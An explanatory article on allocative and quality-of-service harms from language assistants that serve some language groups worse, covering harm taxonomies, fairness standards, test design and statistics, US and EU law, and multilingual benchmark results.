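# Allocative harms from language models that serve some user groups much better than others

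## What an allocative harm is, and how an assistant can cause one

An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly leaves one group of people with less of a resource, opportunity or service than others. Researchers first applied the term mainly to software that makes decisions about people, such as a program that approves loans. A language model, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can also cause an allocative harm by answering questions, if some users get worse, fewer or more expensive answers than others. Often, those users' language, or their way of writing it, rarely appears in the model's training text.

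Two hypothetical neighbors lose their jobs in the same week and are entitled to the same unemployment benefit. Each asks an assistant how to claim it. One writes in English and learns which form to file, where to send it and how soon the claim lapses. The other writes in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and gets a fluent paragraph that names the wrong office and omits the deadline. This kind of harm is hard to identify because the assistant refused nobody, the benefit office treated both claimants alike, and the Tigrinya speaker, who never sees the English answer, has no reason to suspect a problem. Researchers also disagree about whether the harm happens when the claimant reads the bad answer or only once the claim has lapsed.

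### The categories and their history

The distinction between allocative and representational harms dates from "The Problem With Bias", a 2017 paper presented by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, brought it to a much larger audience that December in a keynote at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Crawford said in the talk that an allocative harm "is when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource" (Gizmodo, 2017), and gave the hypothetical example of a bank whose AI keeps denying mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or erasing way, even if no one is denied an opportunity or resource, as when Google Photos labeled Black people as gorillas.

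A representational harm can lead to an allocative one. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use the same case to distinguish the two harms. The advertisements cause a representational harm even if no lender ever sees them, because they spread a racial stereotype. If they lead to discrimination against loan applicants, that is an allocative harm. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) adds that the harms differ in timescale: allocative harms are transactions, which an investigator can examine one by one, while representational harms slowly affect people's beliefs and attitudes.

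The Tigrinya speaker's case fits neither category well, because nobody rejected an application and the assistant said nothing demeaning. A later category, quality-of-service harm, covers systems that work less well for people of one group than for others. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Bird and colleagues. *Fairlearn* (2023), which describes an open-source toolkit for checking the fairness of AI systems, gives the example of a vision system that makes more errors on images of women with darker skin than on images of men with lighter skin. Quality-of-service harm can overlap with representational harm. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* points out that an assistant that handles mainstream American English better than African American Language denies speakers of African American Language some of its benefits and also denies that their way of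 speaking is legitimate.

Quality-of-service harms are harder to distinguish from allocative harms. According to *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), quality-of-service harms can occur even when a system neither allocates nor withholds anything. Yet the same paper classifies recommending a suboptimal payment card to one group as an allocation harm, and recommending products that suit one group less well as a quality-of-service harm. A payment card is a product, so each example could easily be classified as the other kind of harm.

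The most widely used taxonomy of these harms comes from Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 172 articles and frameworks in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and sorted the harms into five categories. Three are the ones above, and the other two cover damage to relations between people and damage to society at large. In this taxonomy, a system causes allocative harm when it withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalized groups in matters that affect material well-being, such as housing, work, social services and health care. People lose opportunities or money, for example by being shown a higher price for the same product. Quality-of-service harms are a separate category that covers alienation, extra labor, and the loss of a service or its benefits. Shelby and colleagues cite speech recognition that got 35 words in a hundred wrong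 for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, and they describe people who changed the way they spoke so that such systems would recognize their words.

Under the taxonomy, the neighbors' case fits both allocative harm and quality-of-service harm. The missing deadline is information about a social service, which points to allocative harm. The assistant also performed worse because of the language of the question, which is a quality-of-service harm by definition. Shelby and colleagues expect such gray areas and warn against treating the categories as strictly separate. A price difference is easier to classify because a user who pays more than another for the same answer has already lost money, regardless of what happens next.

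### Whether worse service is itself an allocative harm

Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* that serving some users worse is itself an allocative harm. They tested how well language models interpret and produce African American Language, a variety of English with its own regular grammar that many African Americans and some other people use. When a model handles one variety less well, they write, "the LLM itself as a resource becomes unfairly allocated", because speakers of that variety can benefit less from it. On this view, a bad answer is a harm even if it leads to no further loss. Similarly, a town library that bought books in only one of the town's two languages would be distributing its books unfairly, even if no reader of the other language failed an exam as a result.

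The drawback of this view is that it includes very small harms. It puts a clumsier limerick in Tigrinya in the same category as a missed benefit, which makes "allocative harm" sound less serious than it did when it referred to mortgages. Deas and colleagues seem aware of this, since the applications they single out as especially unfair are in health, including mental health.

Others reserve the term for the consequences of poor service. Shelby and colleagues write that degraded service in a consequential setting, such as a video for a job application, can lead to allocative harm, which makes the lost job the harm and the poor service its cause. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, say that gaps in performance "may cascade" into allocative harms, which they define as disparities in access to material resources: jobs,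 housing, credit, health care, childcare, education, transportation. Yet even they call the performance gap an "inequitable distribution of utility", which is close to the wording of Deas and colleagues.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) includes services in its definition of allocative harm, but also says that the term emphasizes real-world outcomes, which researchers rarely build tests for. It therefore proposes a substitute, "capability fairness", meaning that a model performs equally well across groups or that any difference is justified. The paper expects performance gaps to lead to harms later, which is reasonable, but it presents this only as an expectation.

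*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) makes the disagreement look smaller by treating quality-of-service harms and allocation harms as effects of the same type. In both, a system's output distributes power, status, resources or opportunities unequally, along the lines of an existing social hierarchy. They differ mostly in timing. A quality-of-service harm often takes effect when the system produces its output, while an allocation harm may take effect then or later, sometimes through a human reviewer. On this view, the Tigrinya speaker would suffer one unequal distribution on reading the answer and perhaps another when the claim lapses.

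How much evidence an investigator needs to support a complaint depends on which definition of allocative harm they use. If the model itself is the resource, the investigator must show that two groups with the same need made comparable requests and that one group got worse answers, consistently enough to rule out chance. A paired test, which sends the same request twice and changes only the user's language, wording or stated identity, can supply most of this evidence. The investigator must also argue that the difference is unfair and that the service matters enough to count as a resource, but does not have to find out what users did with the answers.

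If an allocative harm requires a material loss, the investigator must also show that the Tigrinya speaker relied on the answer instead of phoning the office, that a better answer would have led to a claim filed on time, and that the office would have paid it. Any of the three may be false. People who know that an assistant is poor in their language may not ask it about money, so a large gap in quality may lead to few missed claims, though those people have lost the use of the assistant. A small average gap can still do serious damage if the errors cluster in dates and amounts.

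Neither definition is wrong, and much of the disagreement is about words. The problem arises when someone proves the weaker claim but reports the stronger one. A service gap is a difference in answer quality, refusal rate or price between two user groups with the same need. A measured difference in accuracy between two languages is good evidence of a service gap, but it is not by itself evidence that anyone lost income. The two findings are best reported separately, each with its own evidence.

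A published metric's label is little help in telling allocative harm from quality-of-service harm. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers and linked 198 of them to allocative harm and 53 to quality-of-service harm. The measures in the two groups were often alike, so they sorted them by how each paper framed its work. Only about 7 percent of the allocative measures examined the interaction between a user and the system's output, where the neighbors' trouble began.

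### Users, and people whom a model judges

Most of the older research on fairness concerns people who don't use the system themselves, such as job applicants whose applications a company runs through a model. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of whether ChatGPT responds differently to users with different names, calls this third-person fairness and contrasts it with first-person fairness, which is fairness to the user in the chat. Helping someone write a résumé is a matter of first-person fairness, and Eloundou and colleagues suggest that people may use chatbots more for this than for screening résumés. A single conversation can involve both kinds of fairness. In their example, Lakisha asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily, so a weak draft fails Lakisha as a user and may also keep Emily from getting a job.

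The two situations leave different evidence. A hiring system fills a fixed number of places and produces a list of who got them, so an investigator can compare the share of each group selected. Even there, common metrics can mislead. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten language models score candidates in résumé screening and essay grading, simulated the selection of the top few, and checked whether standard bias metrics predicted the resulting gap between groups. The most obvious metric, the difference between two groups' average scores, had a correlation of 0.89 with that gap for essays but only 0.13 for résumés, which they treat as no correlation.

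Two groups can have the same average score but different selection rates if one group's scores bunch in the middle and the other's spread widely, because the few highest scores, which decide who gets the job, then come mostly from the second group. Cyberey and colleagues had more success with a metric based on rank. Across all possible pairs of one candidate from each group, it is the share in which the model ranks the first group's candidate higher minus the share in which it ranks the second group's higher. This metric correlated with the selection gap at 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays.

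That metric does not apply to an assistant's users, who are not competing for a limited number of good answers. But an average taken over model outputs may still be a poor guide to who ends up with less, and there is no list of which users gained or lost to check it against. Eloundou and colleagues, who had access to real ChatGPT conversations, state that they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they measured.

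Researchers have often neglected to measure allocative harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers commonly measured stereotypes inside a system, for instance in its numerical representations of words, and justified the work by speculating about how those stereotypes might affect a résumé filter that nobody had tested. Cyberey and colleagues found that the four exceptions all studied gender bias in software that guesses people's occupations, which is a different task from making hiring decisions. They found the same limitation in several later papers.

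*The Ethics of AI in Education* holds that researchers have examined allocative harms in more depth than representational ones. That may be true of fairness research in general, but in their survey of language technology, Blodgett and colleagues counted 4 papers offering techniques for allocative harm and 58 for stereotyping alone. They also add to the confusion over categories by classifying differences in performance between groups as representational harm. They explain that most of the papers outside the stereotyping group were too unclear about their purpose to sort further.

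They mainly recommended that authors state which system behaviors are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. One of their questions for future work was what extra burdens communities face when language technology works badly for them. Some of their examples suggest what an answer might include. If a filter for offensive language wrongly flags posts in African American English, the writers may lose posts or have to change how they write to keep them.

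### How a model learns, and how a group can be missing

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers build the list from a large sample of text, so a common English word usually gets its own token, while a word from a language that is scarce in the sample breaks into several pieces. Token counts matter to users because providers often charge by the token and a model can take in only a limited number at once. A language's token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number its English version needs. If the neighbors' question took 20 tokens in English and 60 in Tigrinya, the premium would be 3.

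Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Most of what a model can do in a given language comes from this stage. The resulting model can predict text, but it is a poor assistant. Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this with a small OpenAI model that was asked "What is 44:4". Before the last part of its training, the model explained the figures as a ratio of adults to infants. The finished model divided 44 by 4 and answered 11.

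In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers first train the model on sample requests paired with good answers. Then people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, developers adjust the assistant to produce answers with high scores. A group can therefore be missing from both the pretraining text and the judgments used in post-training. If none of the people comparing answers reads Tigrinya, the reward model has little basis for telling a good Tigrinya answer from a fluent bad one.

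Data coverage is the amount and variety of training and feedback data that fits a group's language and needs. Suresh and Guttag use the term "representation bias" for cases where coverage falls short for people the model will serve. This fault in a sample is easily confused with representational harm, which is a demeaning or erasing depiction. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, took about 45 percent of its images from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. Software trained on it was worse at recognizing a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Representation bias caused this quality-of-service harm, which did not require any demeaning pictures in the collection. Conversely, a group can appear often in the data but mostly as a stereotype.

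Suresh and Guttag note that even with a perfectly proportional sample, a group making up 5 percent of the population will probably get a less reliable model, because training has few examples of it to work from. Training also aims at a low average error, and cutting this group's error rate by ten percentage points lowers that average by only half a point.

Collecting more data about a poorly served group is a natural remedy that works in some cases and not others, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two invented engineers. The first engineer's smile detector misses too many women's smiles, and adding more photographs of women improves it. The second engineer's program predicts which job candidates are suitable and rates women too low. Adding more examples of women doesn't help, because the program learned from ratings that people had given to past candidates, and the new examples came with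 the same kind of ratings.

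## Choosing which users to compare and what equal service means

An investigator can reach very different conclusions about the same assistant depending on which users they compare and how large a difference they count as unfair. They should choose both before testing, because anyone who chooses afterward can pick the groups that happened to differ.

### Choosing the groups

Language is the easiest trait to study because every request shows it. Requests also show dialect and fluency, but an investigator can mistake one for the other. A missing "is" may be regular grammar in African American English or a learner's mistake. Education affects how precisely people word a question and how much of the answer they can use. The right answer can also depend on the user's country. Unemployment rules differ between Canada and Kenya, so an investigator comparing users in the two countries has to write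 separate questions of similar difficulty. A disability may affect the wording of a request, for example if a person with dyslexia misspells the name of a medicine. It may also affect which answers are usable, since a diagram is little help to someone who relies on a screen reader.

Users' language, country and schooling tend to be related. Real questions from Tigrinya speakers and English speakers will probably differ in the country they concern and the writer's schooling, so a gap in accuracy may have little to do with language. Sending the same question in both languages removes those differences, which makes this method better for finding the cause of a gap. But the question may be one that few Tigrinya speakers would ask, so real questions are better for measuring the size of the gap in daily use.

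*Characteristics of Harmful Text* advises choosing comparison groups that reflect past and present differences in power. If an assistant handles both Tigrinya and Amharic badly, comparing the two will show no gap, but comparing them with English will show how poorly it serves both groups of speakers. Existing benchmarks offer limited help. Most of the 17 that the paper classified concerned the people whom a model's text describes, and only four considered harm to the person reading it. The paper also names disability and combinations of traits as understudied.

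Combinations of user traits matter because an average over a broad group can hide a badly served subgroup. Suppose an assistant answers 85 percent of English speakers' questions correctly and 82.5 percent of Spanish speakers', which looks like a small gap. Nine in ten of the Spanish speakers grew up speaking Spanish, and the assistant answers 85 percent of their questions correctly too. The rest learned Spanish after Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, and the assistant answers only 60 percent of theirs correctly.

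Scoring every subgroup separately is difficult because subgroups quickly become too small as more attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hospital records. The test sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Sorting patients by race, age and gender produced 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people. With 6 patients, one error changes the measured error rate by about 17 percentage points. Investigators often drop such small groups or merge them into "other", so any harm to them goes unnoticed.

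Herlihy and colleagues instead use regression to draw on information from related groups. They treat a subgroup's true performance as a sum:

performance = baseline + race term + age term + gender term + term for the exact combination

The 6 Hispanic women over 80 then share a term with all other Hispanic patients, another with all patients their age and another with all women. The model can also include other facts that might explain a difference, such as patients' number of hospital stays in the past year. The fitting procedure, called lasso, minimizes the gap between the estimates and the measured scores, with more weight on larger subgroups, plus a penalty on the total size of the terms. The penalty shrinks a term to zero unless the data support it well. With no penalty, the method returns the raw subgroup scores, and with a very large one it gives every subgroup the same average. Herlihy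 and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best predictions on data held back from the fitting.

In the hospital data, this method gave much more accurate estimates than scoring each subgroup separately, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. It also narrowed the confidence intervals, the ranges likely to contain the true values, by up to 20 percent. Two older, simpler statistical methods were about as accurate but had no standard way to calculate such intervals.

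The method can make a badly served group harder to find because it pulls extreme scores toward the average. When Herlihy and colleagues applied it to speech-recognition software, it lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, whom the software served worst. Some of that correction is justified, since the worst of 32 noisy scores is usually partly due to bad luck. But if an assistant fails one small group and not related groups in the data, the regression will understate the problem. A very low raw score is therefore a reason to collect more data on that group, even if the regression estimate looks acceptable.

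### Three standards of equal service

After choosing the groups, an investigator needs a standard for judging the scores. The three main options are equal quality, the best possible result for the worst-served group, and a minimum that every group must reach. These standards can lead to very different judgments, as four invented versions of an assistant show. Each score is the percentage of benefit questions that a version answers correctly.

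| Version | English | Tigrinya | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Restricted | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Retrained | 78 | 76 | 2 |
| Newer | 95 | 75 | 20 |

The restricted version comes closest to equal quality, while the retrained version serves the worst-served group best. The retrained and newer versions both meet a minimum of 70 percent, so that standard does not rank one above the other.

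The case for equal quality is that people with the same need have the same claim to a service, particularly one that governments and employers expect everyone to use. With this standard, investigators also don't have to decide what quality is good enough, because they can compare each group's service with what the technology already does for the better-served group.

But the restricted version fully satisfies this standard, even though English speakers lose 30 points and Tigrinya speakers gain nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the leveling-down objection. The usual reply, which the philosopher Larry Temkin has defended, is that equality is one value among several. On this view, the restricted version is better in one respect, fairness, but much worse overall, so believers in equality need not choose it. Critics answer that a change that benefits no one isn't better in any respect.

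A more practical reply to the leveling-down objection is that users sometimes compete with each other. If both neighbors apply for the same job with letters that the assistant drafted, a better letter for one reduces the other's chances, so the Tigrinya speaker does benefit if the English letter gets worse. One valid claim for unemployment benefits doesn't displace another, so the objection is strong for most questions about benefits or health but weaker for job applications.

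Judging an assistant by its worst-served group avoids the objection, because the restricted version scores no better than the current one. This standard resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. Developers can train a model to meet it. Its weakness is that it ranks the retrained version above the newer one, even though retraining gives Tigrinya speakers only one more point and English speakers 17 fewer. Under a rule that gave the worst-served group extra weight but not absolute priority, the newer version would probably rank higher.

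A minimum is the most direct check that a service is usable, and an investigator can apply it without a comparison group. It can also vary with the task, and be much higher for questions about drug doses than for requests for poems. One reasonable minimum is the reliability of whatever the person would otherwise use, such as the benefit office's phone line. However, someone has to choose the number, and a provider has an incentive to choose a low one. A minimum also permits any gap between groups that all meet it, including the newer version's gap of 20 points.

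For questions about benefits or health, it seems most defensible to require a high minimum level of performance for every group and an explanation from the provider for any large gap that remains. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* proposes a standard called capability fairness, which allows for such explanations because it accepts performance that is "justifiably different", but it does not specify what counts as a justification.

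The best justification for serving one group less well is that the task differs. If one country's benefit rules are so complicated that trained advisers also make more mistakes with them, the rules may explain a lower score there better than any flaw in the model. Caution can also justify a difference. An assistant that often gets drug doses wrong in Tigrinya may do better to send those users to a pharmacist, but only until its accuracy improves.

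Cost is a weaker justification. A small company may reasonably support only a few languages if it tells users which ones, but a large company that advertises its assistant in Tigrinya has less of an excuse for serving Tigrinya speakers poorly. A shortage of training data may explain a gap in service, but it does not justify it. Herlihy and colleagues similarly argue that "benign" causes such as poor audio quality do not lessen the harm, although knowing the cause helps in designing a remedy.

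### How many questions a test needs

A test with too few questions can miss a serious gap. Suppose an assistant's true accuracy is 85 percent in English and 80 percent in Tigrinya. By convention, an investigator accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). If each language gets its own independent set of questions, the number needed per group is approximately

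n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20] ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are values from the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps take many more questions to detect. In the earlier example, detecting the 2.5-point difference between English and Spanish speakers would take about 3,400 questions per group, compared with only about 50 for the 25-point difference between English speakers and the people who learned Spanish after Quechua. An investigator who suspects that a particular subgroup is poorly served can therefore save a lot of work by testing it directly.

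A paired test often needs fewer questions because it sends the same ones in both languages, so neither language gets a harder set by chance. Only the questions on which the two versions disagree provide evidence of a gap. Suppose the assistant gets 10 percent of questions right only in English and 5 percent right only in Tigrinya. The gap is again 5 points, but the versions disagree on just 15 percent of questions, and the number needed is about

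n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470

The investigator has to grade about 940 answers instead of 1,800. This reduction depends on the same questions being hard in both languages. If success in one language did not predict success in the other, the model would answer 29 percent of questions correctly in only one language, and the test would again need about 900 questions, or 1,800 answers.

These calculations assume that each question provides independent evidence. Repeating one question ten times doesn't meet that assumption, and 900 questions from 30 people may provide much less evidence than 900 from different people. Herlihy and colleagues used 4,282 speech recordings from only 105 speakers to test whether race and gender together affected errors more than their separate effects would predict. They found strong evidence of an extra effect when they treated every recording as independent,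 but could no longer conclude that there was one when they first averaged each speaker's recordings.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. Even if the assistant serves everyone equally, an investigator who makes 32 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level has about an 81 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Investigators can reduce that risk by naming the main comparisons in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each.

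Finding no significant difference between groups does not show that service is equal. Herlihy and colleagues called one result from the hospital data inconclusive because the intervals were so wide. It measured the share of patients whom the system wrongly passed over for extra care. Testing whether a system meets a minimum requires the same caution. If an assistant answers 74 of 100 Tigrinya questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 82 percent, so the result does not show that it meets a minimum of 70 percent.

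### What the law requires in late 2026

The US and EU rules closest to this problem apply to organizations that receive public money or to systems that help make decisions about people, so they mostly do not cover a general assistant that merely gives some users worse answers.

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral harms one group more than others. A gap between languages is usually disparate impact, since few companies intend to serve Tigrinya speakers badly. Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into employment law in 1991, but the main federal law on services is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Title VI doesn't mention language, so people who complain about language usually have to argue that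 they were discriminated against by national origin.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driver's license test, the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies' regulations also prohibited disparate impact, but the Court held that private citizens could not sue to enforce those provisions. That left enforcement to the agencies, which have now largely given it up. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and that December the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its own provisions. It argued that the provisions prohibited conduct the statute allows and pushed organizations to consider race to avoid liability.

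Other departments followed in 2026. The Commerce Department published a matching rule in the Federal Register (2026) in April, as did the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) in June and the Department of Education (2026) in July. HHS, the federal health department, also ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI in July, but said it would still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when judging whether discrimination was intentional. A measured service gap may therefore support a complaint but is unlikely to be enough by itself. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* objects that the old provisions let communities, including people with limited English, challenge policies that looked neutral but harmed them.

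Health care has a more specific rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires health programs to take reasonable steps to give each such person meaningful access. Language help must be free, accurate and timely. A qualified human translator must review machine translations when the text is critical to someone's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the source documents are complex or technical. A court struck down other parts of the Section 1557 rules, but the provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026) concern gender identity, not language access.

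According to the National Health Law Program (2024), these duties cover organizations that receive federal funds, their contractors, Medicare's operations and the insurance marketplaces. A hospital that uses an assistant to translate discharge instructions into Tigrinya therefore needs a translator to check the translation. The requirements are less clear when a hospital's chatbot writes its own answer in Tigrinya, because there is no original text to translate, but the general duty of meaningful access still applies. Lawyers writing on Mondaq call the federal framework ambiguous and conclude that AI can help with translation but cannot replace a qualified translator where the law requires meaningful access. These duties do not cover a patient who asks a general assistant the same question at home.

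The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating data coverage. *Article 10* requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the places and settings where the system will operate. Providers must also identify data gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

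Those duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits on behalf of public authorities, judge people's creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives automated decisions about benefit eligibility as an example. The Commission excludes from the benefits category a tool that matches people with suitable public services and fills in draft applications, because it doesn't evaluate their eligibility. An assistant that only explains how to claim a benefit would probably be excluded too, since it does even less. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the high-risk rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2, 2027.

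The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, extends a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. This legal basis previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers other AI systems and models, including general assistants, in exceptional cases where the use is strictly necessary. A company could rely on it to check whether its assistant serves disabled users worse, for example, but the amendment does not require companies to run such tests.

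Older European equality law may offer a better route for a complaint. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers services offered to the public, and it prohibits neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the provider can justify them objectively. The Tigrinya speaker would still have to show that a gap between languages puts an ethnic group at such a disadvantage.

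## Measuring the gap between languages in accuracy and price

Investigators usually check whether a model serves one language worse than another with a parallel benchmark, in which they ask the same questions in each language and compare the scores. A careless translation, an unreliable grader or a poorly chosen baseline can produce a false gap or hide a real one. Price has to be measured separately, because a model can answer equally well in two languages and still cost several times as much to use in one of them.

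### Running a parallel benchmark

Most investigators translate English questions by machine and ask people to correct the result. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark with 1,000 questions in each of nine languages, shows why the corrections matter. One medical expert scored and corrected each machine translation, and a second scored it separately and checked the corrections. The experts gave the machine translations more than 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Yet when the team tested 14 models on the original and corrected translations of the questions with fixed answers, the corrections changed scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, raising some and lowering others. Some of these shifts cancel out over several sets of questions, but they are about as large as the gap between languages that the team found for the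 best models. An investigator who skips the human check therefore can't tell a small gap from a translation fault.

A comparison with English alone also doesn't show whether a language fares badly because it has little digital text or simply because it isn't English. Adding a second baseline, in another language with plenty of text, separates these explanations. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models professional translations of 150 articles and changed only the language of the article. The models always answered in English, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with a reference answer. The models averaged 0.456 with English articles and 0.078 lower, or about 17 percent, across 16 other languages. But with Portuguese articles they also scored 0.061 lower than with English ones. Measured against Portuguese,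 the average gap for the 16 languages was only 0.016, and the models scored higher with Swahili articles than with Portuguese ones.

Most of the loss in that study therefore came from leaving English, not from moving to a language with little digital text. The scoring may explain part of the loss, because a model that reads an English article can copy its wording into the answer, while a model that reads Portuguese has to translate and may produce a correct synonym that earns no credit. But when people compared pairs of answers and had a preference, they chose the one based on the better-resourced language 61.6 percent of the time, so at least some of the difference between languages is real.

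Investigators can also sort failures by cause after a test. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) did this in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software. They machine-translated English tasks on a simulated phone, with apps such as email and a calendar, into ten languages, and each agent tried every task three times per language. For Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus, a second AI system compared failed attempts with successful English attempts at the same task and judged what had gone wrong. It attributed 55 percent of the gap with English to the agent, 35 percent to the translation and 10 percent to the automatic grader. Five people reviewed 140 of these verdicts and agreed with 128.

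How much of the gap is attributed to translation depends heavily on which failures the investigator inspects. When Claude solved a task in English but never in the other language, the translation was at fault 59 percent of the time. When it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, the agent was at fault in 75 percent of the failures, as expected, since a task the agent can solve once is not broken. If Caciolai and colleagues had looked only at complete failures, they would have blamed translation for most of the gap.

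Grading is also difficult because the AI models used as judges are less reliable in languages with little digital text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) avoids this problem by testing round-trip translation. For example, the model translates an English sentence into Tigrinya, then translates its own Tigrinya back into English without seeing the original. Three judge models compare the two English sentences. On 300 examples, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with the average scores of three professional linguists. A model can still pass by luck if it makes two errors that cancel out. The benchmark also has a grammar test, but its scores can't be compared across languages because linguists chose the hardest sentences they could find for each language separately.

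### Results for questions, reading and translation

On questions with fixed answers, the best closed models, which companies run on their own servers, now lose little accuracy in most languages. *HealMed* compares six higher-resource languages, including English, with Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The five closed models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the second group but still answered 79 to 84 percent of its questions correctly. The nine other models were either open models, which anyone can download, or specialized medical models, and none scored above 60 percent in that group. The three medical models lost 13.6 to 20.8 points despite their specialization.

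An overall score shows little about which users a model fails. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, both averaged about 65 percent across the nine languages, but their gaps between languages were 26.8 and 9.7 points, respectively. Averages over groups of languages can also mislead. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same loss as in Japanese and Chinese, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

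Writing an answer is harder for language models than choosing one from a list of options. When ten models answered medical questions in their own words, the share of poor answers (below 3 out of 5) was 10 percent in English, 47 percent in Swahili and 60 percent in Zulu. Half of the Swahili answers had problems with medical terms, and 17 percent used the wrong language or mixed languages. GPT-5.4, however, scored as well in the group of lower-resource languages as in the higher-resource group. The models rarely refused to answer. The older GPT-4o declined 2 percent of the Zulu questions and none of the English ones, while three newer models almost never declined in any language.

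*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in 12 Southeast Asian languages, using professional translators. On school mathematics, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2 percent in English and averaged 96.4 percent in eight lower-resource languages, among them Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 93.2 percent in English to an average of 36.2 percent in those eight. The gap between the two models is 6 points in English and about 60 points in the eight languages, so a company that compared only English scores might reasonably pick the small model to save money.

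Language models in general translate some languages much better than others. Burkert and colleagues had models translate text into another language and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived, with 1 meaning all of it. The models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French but only about 0.3 for Fijian, Quechua and Guarani. Scores closely followed each language's share of the web.

### Results for agents

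Agents lose more accuracy outside English than models that only answer questions do. In Caciolai and colleagues' test, the success rates of seven agents were between 8.8 and 18.4 percentage points lower in the ten other languages than in English. Those figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which overstates how well an agent serves someone who needs the first attempt to work, such as a person booking a train ticket. Claude's gap was 9.1 points on that measure, 14.0 on a single attempt and 17.5 if all three attempts had to succeed. It could usually find the solution in other languages, but much less reliably than in English.

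One likely reason for the larger gaps is that an agent has to get a series of steps right. If a model handles each step correctly 99 percent of the time in English and 98 percent in Hindi, it will complete about 90 percent of ten-step tasks in English and 82 percent in Hindi. Caciolai and colleagues found that almost all of the extra failures came from taking the wrong number of actions or writing a poor final reply, while errors in amounts and categories hardly increased. Outside English, the three agents they studied most closely also used a larger share of their actions to look things up and a smaller share to make changes.

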